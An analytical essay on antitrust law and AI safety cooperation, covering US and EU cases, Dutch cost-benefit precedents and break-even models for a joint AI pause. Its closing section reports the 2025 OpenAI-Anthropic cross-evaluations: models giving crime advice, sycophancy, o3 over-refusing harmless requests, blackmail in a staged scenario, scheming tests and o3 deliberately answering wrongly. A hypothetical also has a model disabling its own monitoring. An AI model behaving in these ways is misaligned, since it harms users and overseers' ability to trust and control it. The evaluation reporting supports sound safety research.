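The Society had 69,000 members, of whom about 12,000 were consulting engineers. It did not set fees, but from 1964 its code of ethics forbade members to give a client any price information that would let the client compare engineers before choosing one. The client was supposed to choose an engineer on background and reputation, then negotiate a fee, and could turn to another engineer if they failed to agree. An engineer whose client insisted on bids had to withdraw.

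When the government sued in 1972, the Society admitted the essential facts and defended the ban on grounds of safety. It argued that good design is difficult and expensive, and that engineers who had to bid against each other would be tempted to do inferior work. It also argued that clients would hire the lowest bidder regardless of skill, which would endanger the public. The trial court never decided whether these claims were true, because it considered the question irrelevant. The Society appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the trial court should have examined the evidence.

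The Court rejected the Society's safety defence. Under the rule of reason, a restraint can be defended only by arguments about its effect on competition, however reasonable other arguments may be. The defence also counted against the Society, because the ban could protect quality only if it kept prices from falling. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", since Congress had already decided that competition produces better goods as well as cheaper ones. An exception for dangerous products would also leave little of the Act, because badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people.

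The justices did not deny that cheap engineering can be unsafe. They accepted that a client might sensibly care more about safety than price, and that an engineer might sensibly refuse to quote a price before understanding the job. The law allows individual clients and engineers to make those decisions, but the Society had made the decision for every client.

Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that the bidding ban was unlawful, but he was concerned that the majority's broad rule might not leave "enough elbowroom" for applying the Act realistically to professional services (quoted in Vile, 2009, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978)*).

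AI developers might argue that they would take more care if they did not have to compete on speed, which is nearly the same argument the engineers made. Felstead suggests that a court might be more receptive to this argument from AI developers because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not customers. The second point does not distinguish the cases very well, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of a possible AI catastrophe is a better distinction, but nothing in the 1978 opinion suggests that a larger danger would change the answer, and lower courts have to follow that opinion.

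The opinion still allows arguments about safety as a feature of the product. The Court listed safety with quality, service and durability among the things that competition improves. Suppose B's testers find a flaw in A's model that lets strangers read users' private files, and A repairs it. A's customers get a better product, and B faces a stronger competitor. A and B can present this as a benefit to competition without arguing for less competition. They would find it harder to present protection for people who use neither company's models as such a benefit.

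### How lawyers apply the cases to AI

Felstead concludes that a formal pause risks per se treatment, and that a court might refuse to count safety even under the rule of reason. *NCAA* and *Trial Lawyers* strongly support the first conclusion. *Professional Engineers* supports the second where the claimed benefit comes from reduced competition. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection goes further, saying that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts from balancing safety against competitive harm at all. The contributor warns that if courts allowed such balancing, companies could ask them to consider many other social goals too.

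David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, takes nearly the opposite view. According to the French technology site Clubic, he wrote on LinkedIn that when an agreement prevents a catastrophic risk, it increases output and promotes competition, and that the ancillary-restraints doctrine protects it.

His first argument presents safety as a way to preserve output, which is a benefit that courts accept. If an AI disaster would drive away customers or lead governments to close the industry, preventing it could preserve far more output than would be lost to a pause. Suppose that a pause reduces output by 5 units and a disaster would reduce it by 100. The pause then raises expected output only if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than five percentage points. Developers would have to prove a reduction of that size, while the lost output would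 be immediate and easy to see. They would also have to distinguish their argument from the claim that competition would destroy the market, which the appeals court in *NCAA* considered contrary to the Sherman Act.

Lawrence's second argument works only if the pause serves a collaboration. When a joint investigation is what prevents the disaster, the ancillary restraints doctrine can protect a pause, but only for as long as the investigation needs it. If the pause itself prevents the disaster, it is the main agreement and therefore not ancillary. The argument is thus much stronger for a ten-day halt while engineers examine a shared flaw than for a general slowdown.

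John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies have limited their options by talking about a slowdown. He told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, and only then at why. The companies could instead have emphasised joint work on safety protocols and treated later releases as a consequence. The law firm Holland & Knight gives similar advice, contrasting a collective promise to slow down with joint investment in safety research by companies that set their own development timelines.

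This is good advice if the companies intend to do the joint work. The engineers called their rule a matter of ethics, but the Court judged it by its effect on price competition. Developers that wrote a minimal protocol to justify a delay they had already agreed on would probably fare no better, and their earlier statements about slowing down would be evidence against them.

Jonathan Kanter argues that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. This is convincing for testing and for most technical warnings. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, likewise said in 2023 that there was no AI exemption from existing law, but she was talking about enforcement in general, so her remark does not settle how courts should treat safety agreements. Existing law may also already determine whether developers can agree to a pause, but it may forbid them from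 doing so.

An investigation could be a heavy burden even if the government found no wrongdoing. Clubic points out that a federal inquiry into a coordinated slowdown could last several years, require millions of pages of documents and extend to the devices of several hundred employees.

### The European route

The first question under EU law is whether an agreement restricts competition by object or by effect. Restrictions by object are so harmful by nature that the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, does not have to prove their actual effects. For other agreements, the Commission has to show that competition is worse than it would have been without them. The wording of Article 101(1) is a problem for a joint pause in AI development, because its examples of anticompetitive agreements include those that limit production or technical development.

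An agreement can be a restriction by object even if its purpose is good. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice considered a plan by Irish beef processors to cut their industry's capacity by about a quarter. Those that stayed in the industry would pay others to leave. The industry had far more capacity than it needed, and the processors said they were rescuing it from a crisis. The Court still regarded the plan as a restriction by object and told them to make that argument under Article 101(3).

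Hua and Belfield describe two ways for AI developers to reduce their antitrust risk. They can design a measure to stay outside Article 101(1), or they can justify it by its benefits under Article 101(3), which requires meeting all four of that provision's conditions.

**Real benefits.** The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. The companies must show how it does so, and a general hope of safer AI is not enough. Joint testing is a promising candidate. According to a 2023 Commission regulation, which Felstead quotes, joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills. Two safety teams with different methods of attack could fit that description.

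**A fair share for consumers.** Users of the products must receive enough of the benefit to make up for the harm the agreement does them. This is a problem for measures against catastrophes, because they give everyone a little protection rather than giving those users a lot. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on sustainability agreements accept some benefits to society if the consumers concerned substantially overlap with the people who benefit. Developers would have to persuade the Commission to apply the same reasoning to AI safety.

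**Necessity.** Both the agreement and each restriction in it must be indispensable to the benefits. A binding promise to hold back a release would fail this condition if proof that the rival was holding back its own release were enough to achieve the same benefits.

The agreement must not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. Two developers could wait three weeks for test results and still compete on price, service and their next models. If all the leading developers stopped improving their models indefinitely, they would remove much of what they compete on.

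The best European precedent for AI developers is a 2000 decision in which the Commission allowed most of Europe's washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. The Commission counted both buyers' lower electricity bills and the reduction in pollution as benefits. So competitors can agree to take a type of product off the market, and benefits to the public can help justify the agreement. But the manufacturers had an easier case to prove than AI developers would, because a washing machine's electricity use is easy to measure. They were also withdrawing their least efficient machines, whereas a pause in AI would probably hold back the most capable models.

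A few public-interest rules can escape Article 101(1) without meeting these conditions. The Dutch Bar, for example, prohibited lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice held that the rule restricted competition but found no infringement, because the Bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. The Court took the same approach to anti-doping rules in sport in 2006. Under this approach, a restriction must be inherent in pursuing a legitimate aim and proportionate to it.

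In three sports judgments on 21 December 2023, including one on the planned European football Super League, the Court held that the *Wouters* approach does not apply to agreements that restrict competition by object. Companies that have made such an agreement can rely only on Article 101(3). A testing code that keeps companies' engineers from using what they learn about rivals' models might still benefit from *Wouters*, but a pause probably would not. Developers also lack the power to regulate their own field that Dutch law had given the Dutch Bar.

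### When rivals agree not to be safer

Companies that cooperate on safety can agree to do less of it. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings on cleaning diesel exhaust with AdBlue, a liquid that neutralises harmful nitrogen oxides. A car with a larger tank can inject more AdBlue between refills and so clean its exhaust better. Between 2009 and 2014, the manufacturers coordinated the sizes of their tanks and how far cars could travel before a refill. Each learned from this that the others would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required.

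The Commission decided in 2021 that this was a restriction of technical development by object. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million (about $1 billion). Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The manufacturers had not fixed prices, and their cars could meet the legal limits, but they had broken the law by agreeing not to compete to do better than those limits required.

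The Commission accepted some of the manufacturers' cooperation. It told them that they could standardise the filler neck for the AdBlue tank, discuss the liquid's quality and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it, none of which prevented a company from selling a cleaner car.

Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and formerly the second-ranking official in the Antitrust Division, has raised the same danger for AI. According to Clubic, he said that developers who agree not to deploy safety measures could face claims that they manipulated quality, meaning that they agreed not to improve their products. A and B could make this mistake while trying to be responsible. Suppose they agree that a model is safe enough if it refuses 95% of dangerous requests in a shared test. If they also agree not to advertise a higher score, neither has much reason to achieve one. They should set 95%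 as a minimum and leave each company free to exceed it and to tell customers that it has.

### Sorting a test, an exchange and a pause

A company can ask the questions below in order. The answers apply if A and B have limited their joint test as described above, share only technical facts about incidents, and commit to each other to pause.

| | Joint test | Incident exchange | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
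| **Is there an agreement?** | Yes | Yes, though a company that publishes its own incidents needs none | Yes |
| **Does it directly limit output?** | Only through the short wait for results | No | Yes |
| **Does the limit serve a real collaboration?** | Yes, while the test is running | There is no limit to justify | Only if joint work requires the halt |
| **Which benefit could a US court count?** | Flaws that neither company would have found alone | Faster repairs to products | Hard to find one that does not come from reduced competition |
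| **How would EU law probably treat it?** | By its effects, with Article 101(3) as a realistic defence | By its effects | As a restriction by object, with only Article 101(3) left |
| **Likely US treatment** | Rule of reason, with a good defence | Rule of reason, with a good defence | Serious risk of per se illegality |

If the agreement includes a veto over release after a failed test, it adds a pause, and A and B should go through the questions again for that part because the answers depend on the terms. They should also keep release dates out of incident reports, because in Europe exchanging commercial plans with a competitor can itself be a restriction by object.

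A pause can also be made more like the joint test. Suppose B's engineers discover that a model in training can switch off its own monitoring, and A uses the same monitoring software. The companies might halt only the affected training runs for ten days while a joint team finds the cause, then decide separately when to resume. They could plausibly call that halt ancillary to the investigation. An agreement to stop all frontier training until AI is "safe" could not be described that way, because no specific joint work would determine when the pause ended.

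## Estimating benefits and harms in advance

To meet the European conditions, developers must show that users gain enough from an agreement to make up for what they lose. ACM, the Dutch competition authority, has twice compared the size of such gains and losses for agreements with a public purpose, one to close coal-fired power plants early and the other to improve the lives of chickens. Both agreements failed, partly because of choices about what to count that AI developers would also have to make.

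### Five coal plants

In 2013 the Dutch government, employers, unions and environmental groups negotiated a national energy accord. As part of it, electricity producers planned to close five coal plants built in the 1980s, three in January 2016 and two in July 2017. The plants made up about 10% of Dutch generating capacity. Rivals that withdraw capacity together can push up prices, so the producers' association asked ACM for an opinion on the plan.

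ACM first had to determine what would have happened without the agreement. Its *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* assumed that two of the plants would have closed in January 2017 and the other three in January 2022. The agreement therefore brought the closures forward by one to six years, and ACM counted no benefit after 2021.

It then put a price on each kilogram of pollution that the plants would no longer emit:

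| Pollutant | Reduction per year | Price per kg | What the price represents | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | Other measures the country could skip and still meet its limit | €14.1m |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | The same | €10.8m |
| Fine particles | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | Damage to health and life expectancy | €4.4m |

The estimated benefits total about €30 million a year. A model of the Dutch electricity market predicted that the agreement would raise wholesale prices by 0.9%, costing electricity users €75 million a year. The predicted cost exceeded the benefits by €45 million a year.

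The table leaves out carbon dioxide, although the closures would have cut emissions by 4.7 million tonnes a year. European power plants need tradable allowances to emit carbon dioxide, and the total number is capped. ACM reasoned that if the Dutch plants used fewer allowances, other companies would buy the spare ones and emit the same amount elsewhere. A joint pause in AI development has a similar weakness if developers outside it release equally dangerous models in the meantime.

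The producers also said that they would invest in offshore wind only if the closures went ahead. Their consultants claimed a saving of €18 million a year in renewable energy subsidies. ACM found no direct causal link between the agreement and this saving, and even with it, the harms would have exceeded the benefits. ACM also did not resolve doubts about fuel prices or closure dates in the producers' favour, since companies that rely on Article 101(3) have to prove their case.

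Critics complained that ACM had ignored most of the benefits to society. Don, a member of ACM's board, replied in *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market* that the authority had not tried to carry out a full social cost-benefit analysis. It had asked whether the people who would pay more for electricity would get enough in return. He thought that offsetting their losses with benefits to other people was a political decision, and that producers should not be able to harm their customers in the name of a public interest they had chosen themselves.

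The economics ministry made sure the plants closed on schedule anyway, so Noviello and Tey (2021) could check the forecast in their master's thesis, *Green Agreement in the Electricity Market*. They compared daily electricity prices from 2010 to 2020, allowing for fuel prices and weather, and found that prices were about €1.75 per megawatt-hour lower after each round of closures. The closures probably did not cause this drop, because removing supply does not normally make electricity cheaper, and the study had no control group. ACM had predicted a rise of only about 40 cents on an average price of €43, which is easy to miss in a market where prices often moved by €10. The result therefore casts doubt on the forecast but does not refute it.

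Noviello and Tey's work on the benefits is more useful. By mid-2018 the Dutch government had changed how it valued pollution, and the new prices per kilogram were much higher. At those prices, the same reduction in the three pollutants was worth €135 million a year, with a range of €75 million to €165 million. Adding carbon dioxide, which the government had by then begun to count, brought the total to about €400 million. Noviello and Tey also tried a survey in which about a quarter of Dutch consumers said they would pay some €12 a month extra for green electricity. That method gave only €25 million, probably because people are reluctant to pay individually for clean air that everyone breathes.

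Estimates of the benefits of the same closures ranged from €25 million to €400 million a year, against a predicted cost of €75 million. Nobody seriously disputed the amount of pollution. Noviello and Tey advise authorities to state benefits as a range, and this advice applies even more to AI, where nobody can measure the harm that a safety measure prevents.

### The Chicken of Tomorrow

Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors agreed on a higher standard for chicken, called the Chicken of Tomorrow. The birds would belong to a slower-growing breed, live a few days longer and have slightly more space, with 19 per square metre instead of 21. By 2020 the supermarkets would sell no fresh chicken below that standard. They accounted for 95% of the country's sales, so shoppers who wanted cheaper chicken would have had almost nowhere else to buy it.

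ACM had no market price for a chicken's comfort, so it asked shoppers to choose between products. Wolters Kluwer's *Valuing Sustainability?* gives a simplified example. One chicken lived 40 days and costs €8 per kilogram, while another lived 45 days with more space and costs €10. Someone who picks the second values the better conditions at €2 or more per kilogram. Researchers can estimate how much shoppers value each feature by varying the features and prices over many such choices.

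According to Bos, van den Belt and Feindt (2018), in *Animal welfare, consumer welfare, and competition law*, ACM surveyed 1,603 people and found they were willing to pay 82 cents more per kilogram of chicken, 68 cents for the animals' welfare and 14 cents for the environmental improvements. The extra cost was €1.46 per kilogram, and ACM assumed shoppers would bear all of it, so they would lose 64 cents per kilogram. ACM counted the chickens' welfare only to the extent that shoppers would pay for it.

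Yet NL Times' *Survey* (2015) reports that 65% of Dutch people supported the agreement in a poll that an environmental group commissioned after ACM's decision. The two results are compatible, since someone can favour better conditions at some extra cost and still find €1.46 too much. Similarly, a poll in which most people want AI companies to slow down would not show how much they would give up for it.

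The survey may also have understated what the change was worth. *Sustainability Agreements and Social Norms* (Inderst, Rhiel and Thomas, 2022) reanalysed the data from ACM's experiment, in which participants learned whether many or few other shoppers had chosen each product. Its results suggest that people were more willing to choose chicken raised in worse conditions when many others did. If the agreement had made chicken raised in better conditions normal, shoppers might have come to value it more than they did when ACM asked them. Similarly, AI users might put a low value on independent testing as long as most models go without it.

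Still, later events mostly supported ACM's assessment. By July 2017 every Dutch supermarket chain had its own version of the better chicken, without an agreement. ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*, published in 2020, found that virtually all chicken on sale exceeded the standard the companies had planned. This was not obvious beforehand, as Wolters Kluwer had pointed out that selling some organic chicken to willing buyers does not prove that a supermarket can drop its cheapest chicken while its rivals keep selling theirs.

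The failed agreement may even have helped. Bos and colleagues think the shared concept made it easier for supermarkets to standardise better practice. Campaigners were also shaming chains that sold the cheapest meat. The market without the agreement therefore differed from a market where the companies had never discussed one.

### Benefits to people who are not customers

To give more weight to public benefits, ACM then proposed a more lenient approach to agreements that reduce environmental damage. Under its two sets of draft guidelines, the companies would not always have had to compensate their own customers in full. The European Commission did not adopt this approach in its 2023 guidelines, and ACM brought its own policy into line with them, as Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Sustainability and competition from hot topic to business as usual* (2023) describes. However, according to ACM's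 *Businesses can collaborate in order to achieve sustainability goals*, it will still not act against certain agreements that help companies comply with poorly enforced environmental rules or reach environmental goals efficiently.

Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The new EU horizontal cooperation antitrust rules* (2023) describes three kinds of benefit that the Commission now recognises. Suppose that joint testing makes an AI model harder to misuse. The first kind is a direct benefit of using the product, such as users' own files being safer. The second is the value that some users place on knowing the model will not help criminals attack other people. The third is a collective benefit, such as a lower risk of cyberattacks on hospitals, which people enjoy whether or not they care about it or use the model.

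According to Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements*, the product's customers must receive full compensation even when collective benefits count. If a pause costs AI users $4 billion, their own share of the benefits must be worth at least $4 billion, however much everyone else gains.

Developers should therefore work out two totals. The total for users matters under Article 101(3), and the total for society shows whether the measure is a good idea at all. If only the total for society is positive, the developers have a reason to ask a legislature to impose the measure. That total has to include everyone's losses as well as their gains. If developers count the hospital patients whom a pause protects, they also have to count the patients who wait longer for a treatment that the delayed models would have helped to find.

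### A two-month pause in numbers

Suppose several leading AI developers have new models ready and are considering holding them all back for two months to look for dangerous abilities. They need to know how likely a severe incident would have to be for the pause to do more good than harm. The figures in this example are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | What users lose for each month without the new models | $2bn |
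| *T* | Length of the pause | 2 months |
| *L* | Cost of a severe incident | $500bn |
| *r* | Share of the incident's probability that the pause removes | 30% |
| *d* | Share of that gain lost because outsiders catch up | 25% |

Let *p* be the probability that the new models cause a severe incident within a year of release if there is no pause. The pause costs *C* × *T*, or $4 billion. Its expected benefit is *p* × *r* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The two are equal when

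*p* = *C* × *T* / (*r* × (1 − *d*) × *L*) = 4 / (0.3 × 0.75 × 500) = 3.6%.

The pause breaks even if the probability of an incident without it is 3.6%. At that probability, the pause lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points, which reduces expected harm by $4 billion (0.8% of $500 billion), the same amount that users lose. If an incident is less likely than that, the pause costs more than it is worth.

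The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Case | Cost | Share of risk removed, after losses to outsiders | Harm counted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $4bn | 22.5% | $500bn | 3.6% |
| Pause removes only 10% of the risk before those losses | $4bn | 7.5% | $500bn | 10.7% |
| Only harm to users counts (20% of the total) | $4bn | 22.5% | $100bn | 17.8% |
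| Pause compared with joint testing | $3.5bn extra | 7.5% extra | $500bn | 9.3% |

In the third case, developers have to justify the pause by its benefits to their own users. An incident is as harmful as before, but four fifths of the harm falls on other people and doesn't count, so the required probability is five times as high.

The last row matters most for choosing between measures. Suppose the developers could instead test each other's models, which would cost users $0.5 billion and remove 20% of the risk. The pause would cost $3.5 billion more and remove 30% of the risk, so it is the better choice only if *p* is above 9.3%. If the probability of an incident is 5%, the pause is better than doing nothing, but joint testing has an expected net benefit of $3.25 billion, twice that of the pause.

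Even this comparison overstates the pause's advantage over testing, because it assumes that outsiders cancel a quarter of the benefit of both. If testing hardly delays the models, outsiders have little time to catch up, so testing removes the full 20% of the risk. The pause removes 22.5%, which means it costs $3.5 billion more than testing but removes only 2.5 percentage points more of the risk. The break-even probability rises to 28%.

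If each developer would have waited a month without the agreement, the agreement adds only the second month, which costs $2 billion. Testers probably find the most obvious flaws first, so the second month may remove less risk. If the first month removes 20% of the risk and the second another 10 percentage points, the second month breaks even at 5.3%.

The formula also leaves out any harm to competition that continues after the pause. Rivals that have learned to trust each other might compete less hard on price. If 200 million subscribers each paid $1 a month more for a year as a result, they would lose another $2.4 billion, raising the original break-even probability from 3.6% to 5.7%. But the formula also treats a 1% risk of losing $500 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $5 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, which favours the pause.

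### Where the inputs could come from

The monthly loss *C* is how much more the new models are worth to users than the models they already have, not the developers' lost revenue. Developers could estimate it with a survey like ACM's, in which subscribers choose between today's model at one price and a better model at a higher price. If 200 million people would pay $10 a month more for the new models, a month's delay costs them $2 billion. Developers could compare the answers with how many customers paid for earlier upgrades.

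Past evaluations are probably the best source for estimating the reduction in risk, *r*. Suppose users and researchers eventually discovered ten serious flaws in earlier models, and two more months of testing would have found four of them, three of which the developers could have fixed. That would support an *r* of 30% if all ten flaws were equally dangerous. But flaws rarely are equally dangerous, and testers may catch several minor ones and miss the one that causes a disaster.

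The loss to outsiders, *d*, depends on how far behind they are and how many people would use their models. If outsiders have a quarter of the market and release comparable models during the pause, 25% is a reasonable starting estimate. The estimate should be higher if customers switch to the outsiders' models.

Developers should estimate the cost of an incident, *L*, from a specific scenario, such as a cyberattack that shuts down part of a power grid for two weeks. They can estimate the economic losses from past blackouts and value deaths using regulators' figures. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so $500 billion equals roughly 38,000 deaths. ACM based its price for fine particles on a similar valuation of health and life expectancy.

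Incident data provide little information about the probability *p* of an event that has not happened yet. Suppose that 30 earlier releases caused no severe incident. If each had carried a 3.6% risk, there would still have been a one-in-three chance of no severe incident. At 9.5%, the chance would have been one in 20. Developers therefore cannot tell from the record whether the true risk is above or below the break-even figure. Newer models may also be more dangerous than the old ones.

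Expert forecasts can fill part of the gap, but they vary widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, gave about 2%. Developers should ask forecasters outside their companies about a specific incident over a much shorter period. They should ask each forecaster for the probability with and without the measure, because the difference gives an independent estimate of *r*.

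Developers can then change one input at a time and leave the others at their original values:

| Input | Favourable value | Break-even | Unfavourable value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly loss to users | $1bn | 1.8% | $3bn | 5.3% |
| Reduction in risk | 40% | 2.7% | 10% | 10.7% |
| Gain lost to outsiders | 10% | 3.0% | 50% | 5.3% |
| Cost of an incident | $1,000bn | 1.8% | $200bn | 8.9% |

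With these ranges, the developers would learn most from better evidence about how much risk the pause removes and how much an incident would cost. A more accurate figure for outsiders would change the result less. The break-even probability is 0.6% if all the inputs take their favourable values and 60% if they all take their unfavourable values. The developers should report these extremes too, though the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

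### What economists have modelled

Published models are more useful for reasoning about benefits and harms than for estimating their size. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. Felstead cites their finding that hostility between teams can make a disaster more likely, which supports the case for cooperation. But they also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has a stronger reason to take risks. An exchange that reveals how advanced each company's models are could therefore do harm even if everyone joins it in good faith.

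In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how quickly society should adopt a technology whose dangers it discovers over time. In their model, gradual adoption is best because society can learn about the risks before it relies on the technology everywhere. This suggests that much of the value of a joint pause comes from what developers learn during it, so a two-month pause without additional tests might have an *r* close to zero.

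*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) weighs faster economic growth against the risk of human extinction. Under one common assumption about how much people value extra income, the model implies that a risk of about one in three is acceptable in return for very rapid growth. If people care less about becoming richer once they are already rich, the acceptable risk falls sharply. It rises again if AI also helps people live longer, because forgoing AI would then mean shorter lives. Jones considered decades of growth, so his figures cannot be applied to a two-month delay.

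According to Noviello and Tey, theoretical studies by Maarten Pieter Schinkel and others found that companies selling differentiated products invest least in sustainability when they are allowed to coordinate those investments. Each company normally invests partly to attract customers from its rivals, and an agreement removes that reason. AI models are differentiated products too. If developers now compete partly on safety, an agreement on how much safety work each should do could make *r* negative.

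### The objection that the numbers are guesses

A sceptic could fairly say that nobody knows these inputs, and that multiplying guesses only makes them look scientific. The coal estimates changed by a factor of more than ten even though engineers can calculate what a power plant emits. AI developers would be estimating how a pause would affect an incident when neither has ever happened, and they would have a stake in the answer.

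A break-even figure is useful even when nobody knows the probability of an incident, because it shows how high someone must think that probability is to support the measure. People who disagree about the measure can then debate the risk itself. For example, if the developers' other assumptions are right, someone who puts the risk at 1% should oppose the two-month pause, while someone who puts it at 20% should prefer the pause even to joint testing, provided that outsiders weaken both measures equally.

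This reply only partly succeeds, because the other four inputs are still guesses. But people can solve the same equation for whichever input they disagree about most. If they agree that the risk is about 2%, the pause has to remove at least 53% of it to be worth $4 billion. A reviewer can compare that figure with what extra testing has achieved before, and would probably find it implausibly high.

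The method works badly when *L* is enormous. If an incident would cost $500 trillion, the break-even probability of the pause falls below 0.004%, and almost any measure that reduces the risk at all looks worthwhile. The debate should then focus on whether the measure does reduce the risk, since hostility, secrecy and competition can each raise or lower it. Developers should also keep comparing the measure with alternatives such as joint testing, because a huge *L* makes those look better too.

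A break-even figure is not proof either. ACM made the electricity producers bear the uncertainty in their own forecasts. AI developers should expect the same in Europe, so they need a measure that passes even under cautious assumptions. In the example, joint testing breaks even at 3.3% when only harm to users counts, while the pause has a higher break-even point, 3.6%, even when harm to everyone counts.

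## Joint testing and shared test standards

OpenAI and Anthropic tried joint testing in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. Both published their findings on 27 August. The models are long out of date, but the exercise is still a useful guide to what a rival's testers can add.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025

Both companies tested models that were already public, through the programming interface (API) that any paying software developer can use. Each relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside its models, because the filters would have blocked the tests.

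*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. The main tool was an auditing agent, a version of Claude that generated unusual situations and played the user in long conversations. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, in most cases without information identifying the model being tested. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

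On most of these tests, o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially when a simulated user wanted help with a crime. If their standing instructions encouraged cooperation, they usually gave detailed advice in response to a direct request. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, from flattery to endorsing a user's delusions. But o3 was the most likely to refuse harmless requests, with high scores for this in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a fictional scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, o3 took it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

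OpenAI (2025) tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in four areas:

| Area | One of the tests | Result for the Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the operator over the user | Users try to extract a hidden password | Perfect scores, as for o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (tricks that defeat safeguards) | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of errors by the automatic grader |
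| Not inventing facts | Factual questions without web access | Few false answers about people, but refusals of up to 70% |
| Scheming | 13 staged conflicts of goals, with 100 runs of each | Almost no difference between the companies' models |

Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models. OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming tests against its own smaller models, so the tests may have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only setup that it had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using software tools in about 6% of conversations, which Bowman and colleagues attributed almost entirely to their own setup.

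The exercise is weaker evidence for joint testing than its publicity suggests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's results generally matched its own existing research priorities, although some tests, such as those for whistleblowing, covered less familiar areas. Anthropic learned about limitations in its models and ways to improve its tests. But when describing what they had learned, neither company said how many serious flaws its own tests had missed, which is the figure a written justification would need most.

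Several later steps relied on outsiders or on published tools. In October 2025, Anthropic released Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on the risk that its models might sabotage human oversight, along with an independent review by METR. Anthropic also released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. A rival can run Petri without any joint project. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Musk proposed in September 2026 that competing developers test one another's models before release. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have since signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", agreeing to allow some independent testing and to develop common technical standards. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety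 and security*.

### A justification for three developers

Suppose that developers A, B and C want to repeat the exercise with unreleased models. They first run a pilot on three models that are already on sale. Each company lets the other two test its model and gives an outside laboratory the same access. The core of their written justification might then read as follows, with invented figures:

> In 2027, A, B and C will each test the other two companies' next flagship models once before release. The tests last at most 15 working days and cover deception, sabotage of human oversight and help with serious crimes. Each company then decides alone whether and when to release its model. In-house testing is not enough, because outsiders in the pilot found 20 serious flaws that the developers' own tests had missed. An independent laboratory is not enough either, because it found 14 of the 20. Only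 the rivals' teams found the other six, four of them with tools that their companies cannot safely publish. Testers need a nearly final version of the model, without its external filters but with its private reasoning text and usual software tools. They work on the developer's computers and take no copies away. They may use what they learn to improve their own companies' safety tests, but they may not train a model on the tested model's answers, tell product staff about its abilities, or work on a competing product for six months.

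The claim about in-house testing is the easiest to support. To test how a model behaves under pressure, a team has to choose the setting, the characters, the temptation and much else, and Bowman and colleagues doubt that one team can explore all the useful combinations. Developers also publish much of this research late or never, so they cannot simply copy each other's best tests.

The claim about the laboratory is harder to support. Rivals have advantages that an outside evaluator may lack, including experience of training similar models and access to special versions of their own. Anthropic's auditing agent, for example, was a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 4, which complies with requests that the public version would refuse. A laboratory could use such a model only if Anthropic lent it one, which Anthropic could do. If A, B and C can lend the laboratory the tools that found four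 of the six remaining flaws, only the other two flaws can justify letting rivals see the models.

A critic could also cite Anthropic's own conclusions. Bowman and colleagues expect closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organisation and often require expertise in unfamiliar models. They think openly releasing test materials may scale better. A competition authority could reasonably treat open release as a less restrictive alternative, so A, B and C would have to explain why they cannot publish the tools. They might, for instance, have evidence that criminals could use the tools to attack models.

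The companies can more easily justify access to a model's private reasoning text. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 believed that it would lose some of its abilities if it scored above 50%, and its reasoning showed it planning to answer questions wrongly on purpose. A tester who saw only the answers might have thought o3 was bad at the subject. In 2025, OpenAI could quote Claude's reasoning in its report, but Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Developers keep this text private because a competitor could train a model on it, so under the draft it stays on the developer's own computers.

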